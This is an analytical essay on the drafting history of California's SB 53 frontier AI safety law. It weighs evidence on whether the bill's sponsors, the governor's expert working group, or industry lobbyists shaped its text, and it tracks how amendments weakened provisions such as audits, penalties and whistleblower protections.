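This selectiveness gives critics their best argument from the text. Most of SB 53's duties depend on its definition of catastrophic risk, which did not come from the working group. The February bill already defined "critical risk" as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. It listed four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, crimes that a model commits with little human involvement, and a model escaping its developer's control. The enacted law lowers the casualty threshold to 50 and tightens the wording, but keeps the four dangers.

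In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented this definition as a response to the working group's advice to focus on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. That may be a good defense of the definition, but the definition can't have come from that advice, because the February text was written before even the draft report.

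The working group surveyed a much broader range of risks than the law covers, including scams, bias, privacy violations and disruption of the labor market. It rated the evidence for some of these harms as better established than the evidence for AI-enabled biological attacks or loss of control. A legislature that started from the report alone could reasonably have written a law about fraud or discrimination. The choice to legislate about catastrophes fits the priorities of Encode and Secure AI Project, but it also fits those of Wiener, who had already made catastrophic harm the subject of SB 1047. One therefore cannot tell from the text whether the sponsors persuaded him or he already agreed with them.

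The report did make that choice easier to defend. Its final version added evidence, much of it from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that models were getting closer to giving useful help with weapons or cyberattacks. Wiener quoted part of this passage when he announced the July amendments.

### How officials and the report's writers describe the link

Senator Scott Wiener's description of the link became stronger over time. In July he said that the new provisions "draw on" the recommendations, and in a September press release, after the bill had passed, he said that it "enacts recommendations of" the working group. Newsom's signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), described the law as "responsive to the recommendations". His signing statement, as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB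 53*, included the words "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", which nearly match a phrase in the report. Like Wiener, Newsom had a reason to stress the link, because it explained why he was signing a bill from a senator whose previous bill he had vetoed.

The working group's three leaders were more careful, saying in a joint statement in the governor's announcement that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. They endorsed its direction without saying that it carries out their recommendations. Scott Singer, one of the report's two lead writers, was warmer. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) presented SB 53 as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence, which the report had recommended.

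In November 2026 Singer, Cuéllar and eleven others published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie study of how to put SB 53 into practice. They treat the law as an example of an approach "first outlined" in the California report. This is good evidence that people who worked on the report recognize their ideas in the law, though they have an interest in crediting their own work. "First" overstates the report's originality, since SB 1047 and the developers' voluntary commitments had already relied on safety protocols and disclosure. They also say that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

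The study's author notes say that Cuéllar has since gone to Anthropic, which supported SB 53, and that two other co-authors, Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, have joined Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. These moves are not evidence that Open Philanthropy influenced the 2025 report, because all three came after SB 53 became law and neither Clare nor Phillips-Robins is among the report's listed writers. Dean Ball, who had accused CAIS of drafting SB 1047, was on the study's advisory group.

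### How far the match answers the critics

The supporters' reply is strongest where the report has details that SB 1047 lacked, such as the criteria for reviewing thresholds, and weaker where the two agree. SB 1047, which a CAIS affiliate and Encode had sponsored a year before the report, already included safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection. When the working group recommended similar measures, it gave Wiener a good reason to bring some of them back in a form that Newsom would find hard to reject. The sponsors could then get much of what they already wanted from a law that followed the governor's experts.

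That history still counts against the stronger version of the critics' claim, because a group of academics with no bill to promote reached similar conclusions, as Ball did after the veto. The working group was open to input from advocates. It invited comments, and at least a quarter came from nonprofits and civil society, but at least a quarter also came from industry and at least another quarter from academia. The working group did not identify the commenters, so the report does not show whether any of SB 53's sponsors were among them.

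Matching texts also can't show who wrote the July amendments. Wiener's staff or a sponsor could have turned the report's recommendations into legal language. Whoever did so had a lot of freedom, because the experts had left legislators to decide what counts as a catastrophe, how quickly to report an incident, how much to fine a developer and whether to pass a law at all.

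## The legislative record and participants' accounts of the drafting

The public record shows that the sponsors of SB 53 took part in the negotiations, but not who wrote the bill's wording. Encode says it won at least one point that industry wanted removed. But in the last weeks before passage, amendments meant to satisfy opponents removed or weakened several provisions the sponsors had backed. This evidence fits the claim that the sponsors helped write the bill, but falls well short of showing that they wrote it.

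### How a California bill gets its wording

A bill's author decides what to introduce and which amendments to propose. Lawyers in the Office of Legislative Counsel, a nonpartisan agency, put the text into legal form. They work from what the author's office sends them, which can include language from a sponsor, a company or another state's law. Committees can demand changes before approving a bill. The governor can veto a bill, so the governor's staff often negotiate over it before it passes.

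SB 53 was amended seven times, according to LegiScan's history of the bill. Two of those rounds are labelled "author's amendments", including the July round that added most of the law's duties. Wiener is therefore formally responsible for those changes, but the label does not show who drafted them. The last two rounds came on 2 and 5 September, after the Assembly Appropriations Committee had released the bill from its "suspense file", where it decides in private which of hundreds of bills advance. The Assembly suspended one of its rules for the 5 September amendments, then sent the bill back to its privacy committee for another hearing.

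Reporters at the San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who had made the September changes. Wiener told them on 17 September that he could not recall many of the details, and his office said it was "unable to answer" questions about who had edited individual lines. His spokesman, Erik Mebust, said only that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the reporters requested legislative records, the Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. It cited an exemption that allowed, but did not require, it to withhold those communications.

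LAist's *California leaders negotiate major policy changes in secret as legislative session ends* describes such secrecy as "par for the course" in Sacramento, so it is not a sign that anyone was hiding the sponsors in particular. But because of it, neither critics nor supporters can prove whether the sponsors wrote the text.

### What the "source" line proves

Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) names the three sponsors on its "SOURCE" line, but the Legislature uses that term loosely. The California Legislature's analysis of a bill to audit the February 2025 bar exam gives the source as "Author", meaning the legislator. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) names the California Commission on Uniform State Laws as the source of an antitrust bill. That commission promotes model laws meant for many states, so it may well have supplied much of that bill's text.

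The line can therefore refer to a group that drafted the bill or to one that mostly recruited supporters. For SB 53, it shows that the three groups formally backed the bill as Wiener's partners, which nobody disputes.

In a letter in the same document, Secure AI Project and allied groups matched the bill's provisions to passages in the experts' report, and said that one sentence in the report "forms the basis for 22757.12(c)(3)". They also traced parts of the safety protocols to a Stanford index that scores developers on how much they disclose. The letter reads as though the groups knew where the drafters had found their material, although an outsider could have worked some of this out by comparing the documents. If they did know, that helps both sides of the dispute, because it suggests that a sponsor was close to the drafting and that the drafters were following the governor's experts.

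The press releases of 9 July also suggest this closeness. Senator Scott Wiener and Encode AI (2025) both announced that "the new provisions draw on the recommendations" of the experts. The identical wording almost certainly means that the two offices coordinated the announcement. Such coordination is normal between a bill's author and its sponsor, and it is little evidence about the statute itself.

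### What the sponsors say they did

The best evidence for the sponsors' influence comes from Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that grew out of the effective altruism movement, she said that outside advocates in California can be in the room as co-sponsors when legislators settle a bill's details. She added that on both SB 1047 and SB 53, "we were in the room for a lot of those negotiations".

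Revanur gave the example of SB 53's coverage of models that a developer uses internally but has not released. She said this was "primarily the result of us really negotiating really hard" against industry lobbyists who wanted it removed. The provision matters because a company's most capable model may be unreleased.

Other documents partly support her account. In a September letter reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, three business groups still objected to the requirement to send the state a summary of internal risks every three months. The provision survived, but in a reduced form, since the final amendments made the summaries confidential. Encode may have saved it, but the idea was not Encode's alone. The committee quoted the governor's experts on the need to oversee internal testing as well as released products, and in its letter Secure AI Project credited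 their report for this part of the bill.

The Decoder also wrote that Encode helped draft the bill. This is plausible, since the same people had worked on SB 1047 the year before. In *Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, Precision-Guided Podcast interviewed Thomas Woodside, later of Secure AI Project, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode about that work, which included "amending the bill in response to feedback". When Wiener presented SB 53 to an Assembly committee, he brought representatives of two of its sponsors to testify, Adam Billen of Encode and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, according to a CalMatters transcript.

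Revanur also described limits to this influence. She said that "so many of those decisions were downstream of" Wiener, and that the experts' recommendations on transparency and whistleblowers "ended up being the core bones of SB-53". These remarks deserve more weight than her claims of credit because she made them when she had reason to play up her group's part. The interviewer had just suggested that Encode's advocacy might not have made the difference.

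### What the sponsors lost

The bill was strongest in July. The committee listed a dozen ways later amendments narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". The table shows the most important ones.

| Provision | July 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
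| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Included | Removed |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it could lead to safety risks | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
| Risk assessments of internally used models | Public | Confidential summaries sent to the state |

The 2 September text, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it, already had the $500 million threshold but still protected contractors. By 5 September the bill no longer protected them, and the committee called it "extremely light-touch", having called it "light-touch" three days earlier. The second September round also created a lighter set of duties for smaller developers. This was a clear relief for companies earning between $100 million and $500 million, which would have faced the full requirements under the July text, but a small new burden for companies earning less,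 which the July text had left out.

The audit requirement was the sponsors' most painful loss. Revanur called audits "very central to the bill originally" and said that the sponsors "had to negotiate away" the requirement. The committee noted that audits had matched the emphasis on independent evaluation by the governor's experts, so this was one of the few points on which the sponsors and the experts agreed and still lost.

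The new wording on stolen weights troubled both a sponsor and a donor. Woodside told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model could train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which funds Encode, said such a theft should be "a huge, huge red flag" even before anyone gets hurt. This change would be hard to explain if donors had controlled the text. The amendments also limited "loss of control" incidents to those that cause death or injury, which may be why the law did not cover the OpenAI hack that Pho reported on in 2026.

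Dropping whistleblower protections for contractors is a less clear-cut loss for Encode, which may have given them up fairly willingly. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy both told the San Francisco Public Press that they regretted the narrower protections. Gandhi defended the compromise, saying that companies had warned Wiener's team about leaks of proprietary information and that Encode took seriously their fear of employees abusing the protections.

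In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments to strengthen the bill. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also asked Wiener at a hearing why a catastrophe had to involve 100 people. Mebust's explanation of that figure was "We had to pick a number." The final law says 50, and the threshold could have been lowered without any involvement from the experts or the sponsors.

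### What the companies and trade groups wanted

After the experts' report came out, Wiener wrote to several AI companies asking for "feedback and suggestions to improve this bill", according to a Politico story cited by the San Francisco Public Press. He also held talks with TechNet, a trade group.

Anthropic was the only major developer to support the bill publicly. Mebust said the company had provided "technical assistance", and it also hired a Sacramento lobbying firm. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and said the bill would formalize what it and its competitors already did. It also argued that without a law, companies might be tempted to cut back on safety to compete. A critic could call this support self-interested, since a company has little to change when a law matches its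 existing practice. But if helping with the text counts as writing the law, Anthropic could also be called one of its authors.

OpenAI's position is less clear. It wrote to Newsom asking that the state treat companies following federal or European rules as complying with its own, but *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* notes that the letter did not mention SB 53. Revanur, citing conversations in Sacramento, said that OpenAI was not formally opposed by then but was "actively lobbying against" the bill there. The final law lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules as equivalent if they are at least as strict. This resembles the federal half of OpenAI's request, though nothing shows that the letter led to it.

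Google took no public position. Meta did not publicly oppose the bill either, and after the signing its spokesman called the law "a positive step", according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025).

Two trade associations, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed the bill outright, and the Chamber of Progress called its definition of catastrophic risk "vague and overreaching". Three others, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless amended. They thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but still wanted 60 days to fix violations before facing a penalty, and no special whistleblower rules for AI. They got neither, so industry, like the sponsors, did not dictate the text.

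Even so, the opposition was much smaller than in 2024. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organizations against SB 1047, while the September committee analysis lists nine against SB 53. Several journalists concluded that industry had largely won, as in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Wong (2025), in *State Yields on AI Laws*, reported activists' view that technology companies had weakened AI bills that year by threatening to leave the state. The best evidence for this view comes from New York, where OpenAI and a super PAC funded by OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied the governor to bring a stricter state bill into line with SB 53. The San Francisco Public Press called SB 53 an "industry-preferred law", which is probably an overstatement, since a company can prefer SB 53 to a tougher bill and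 still wish that neither existed. But companies are unlikely to have held up SB 53 as a model if they thought its sponsors had got everything they wanted.

Legislators had the final say. The Assembly passed the bill 59–7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29–8 the next day, according to LegiScan's roll calls. The Senate floor analysis lists the Assembly vote as 45–7, but that was an interim count with no roll call available. The Senate had passed the bill unopposed in May, when it contained only CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, so the no votes came after the bill's main duties were added.

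### From "sponsored" to "written by"

None of this supports the conclusion that the bill's sponsors wrote it. They probably supplied some language and certainly argued over it, as did Anthropic, the trade groups, the governor's office and at least one committee. The three sponsors also had different priorities. When the Assembly passed the bill, Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025) put public computing ahead of safety, while Encode was proudest of the bill's coverage of internal models.

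Critics have a better argument that a handful of donors who fear an AI catastrophe can influence which problems lawmakers take up, even if the donors never see a draft. Legislators have little time and few experts on staff, so a problem is more likely to get a bill if someone pays people to work on it for years, and these donors can pay for those people.

Revanur's account supports this argument more than any critic's does. She said that the campaign for SB 1047 made lawmakers familiar with regulating frontier AI, built a working relationship with Wiener's office and got Newsom's attention. According to her, the governor then convened the experts who "paved the path for SB-53". If she is right, the sponsors helped bring about the report that supporters cite as the independent source of the law. Advocates would then have helped choose the question the experts were asked, though this wouldn't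 make the experts less independent.

One good but incomplete reply to the argument is that bills in Sacramento routinely have outside sponsors, including unions, business groups and professional associations. The Legislature's standard analysis has a line for naming them. SB 53 was therefore not unusual in having outside sponsors, but a routine practice can still favor whoever can afford to take part.

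Wiener's interest also may not have started with a lobbyist. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story* quotes a New York Times report that he got the idea for SB 1047 at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, among researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers. A critic could answer that the donors fund these same social circles. That objection may have some merit, but funding a social circle is a much looser kind of influence than paying for a law.

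The most persuasive reply is that money for one cause did not keep others off the agenda, and getting on the agenda did not guarantee success. In the same year, legislators passed a bill to make companion chatbots safer for children, but Wong reports that Newsom vetoed it after the industry fought it. Newsom also vetoed SB 1047, which had the same kind of backing as SB 53. Concentrated funding seems to have gotten the sponsors heard, while the governor and the industry had more say over what became law.

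### From donors' motives to the law's merits

Even if donors did set the agenda, SB 53 would not necessarily be a bad law. Tallinn's reasons for giving money don't affect whether 15 days is a sensible deadline for reporting an incident, or whether $1 million is enough to deter a company worth hundreds of billions. Readers can also judge the Signals Network's complaint that the law protects too few people, and the Chamber of Progress's complaint that it asks too much of developers, without knowing who paid Encode.

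Motives are a fair reason to look harder at some provisions, especially those where the sponsors' expertise had no outside check. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that negotiations over a bill like this need advocates who know AI safety in depth, but legislators who depend on specialists may not notice what the specialists leave out. There is a stronger case for scrutinizing the definition of catastrophic risk, which was in the bill before the governor's experts reported, than the coverage of internal models. The experts had raised the same concern about internal models as the sponsors, and the companies had every chance to object.

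Constantin reported that in August 2026 OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53. The request shows that a company with no sympathy for the sponsors could come to want a stronger law. It is not evidence of who drafted the 2025 text, and it does not prove that the sponsors' original proposals were right.
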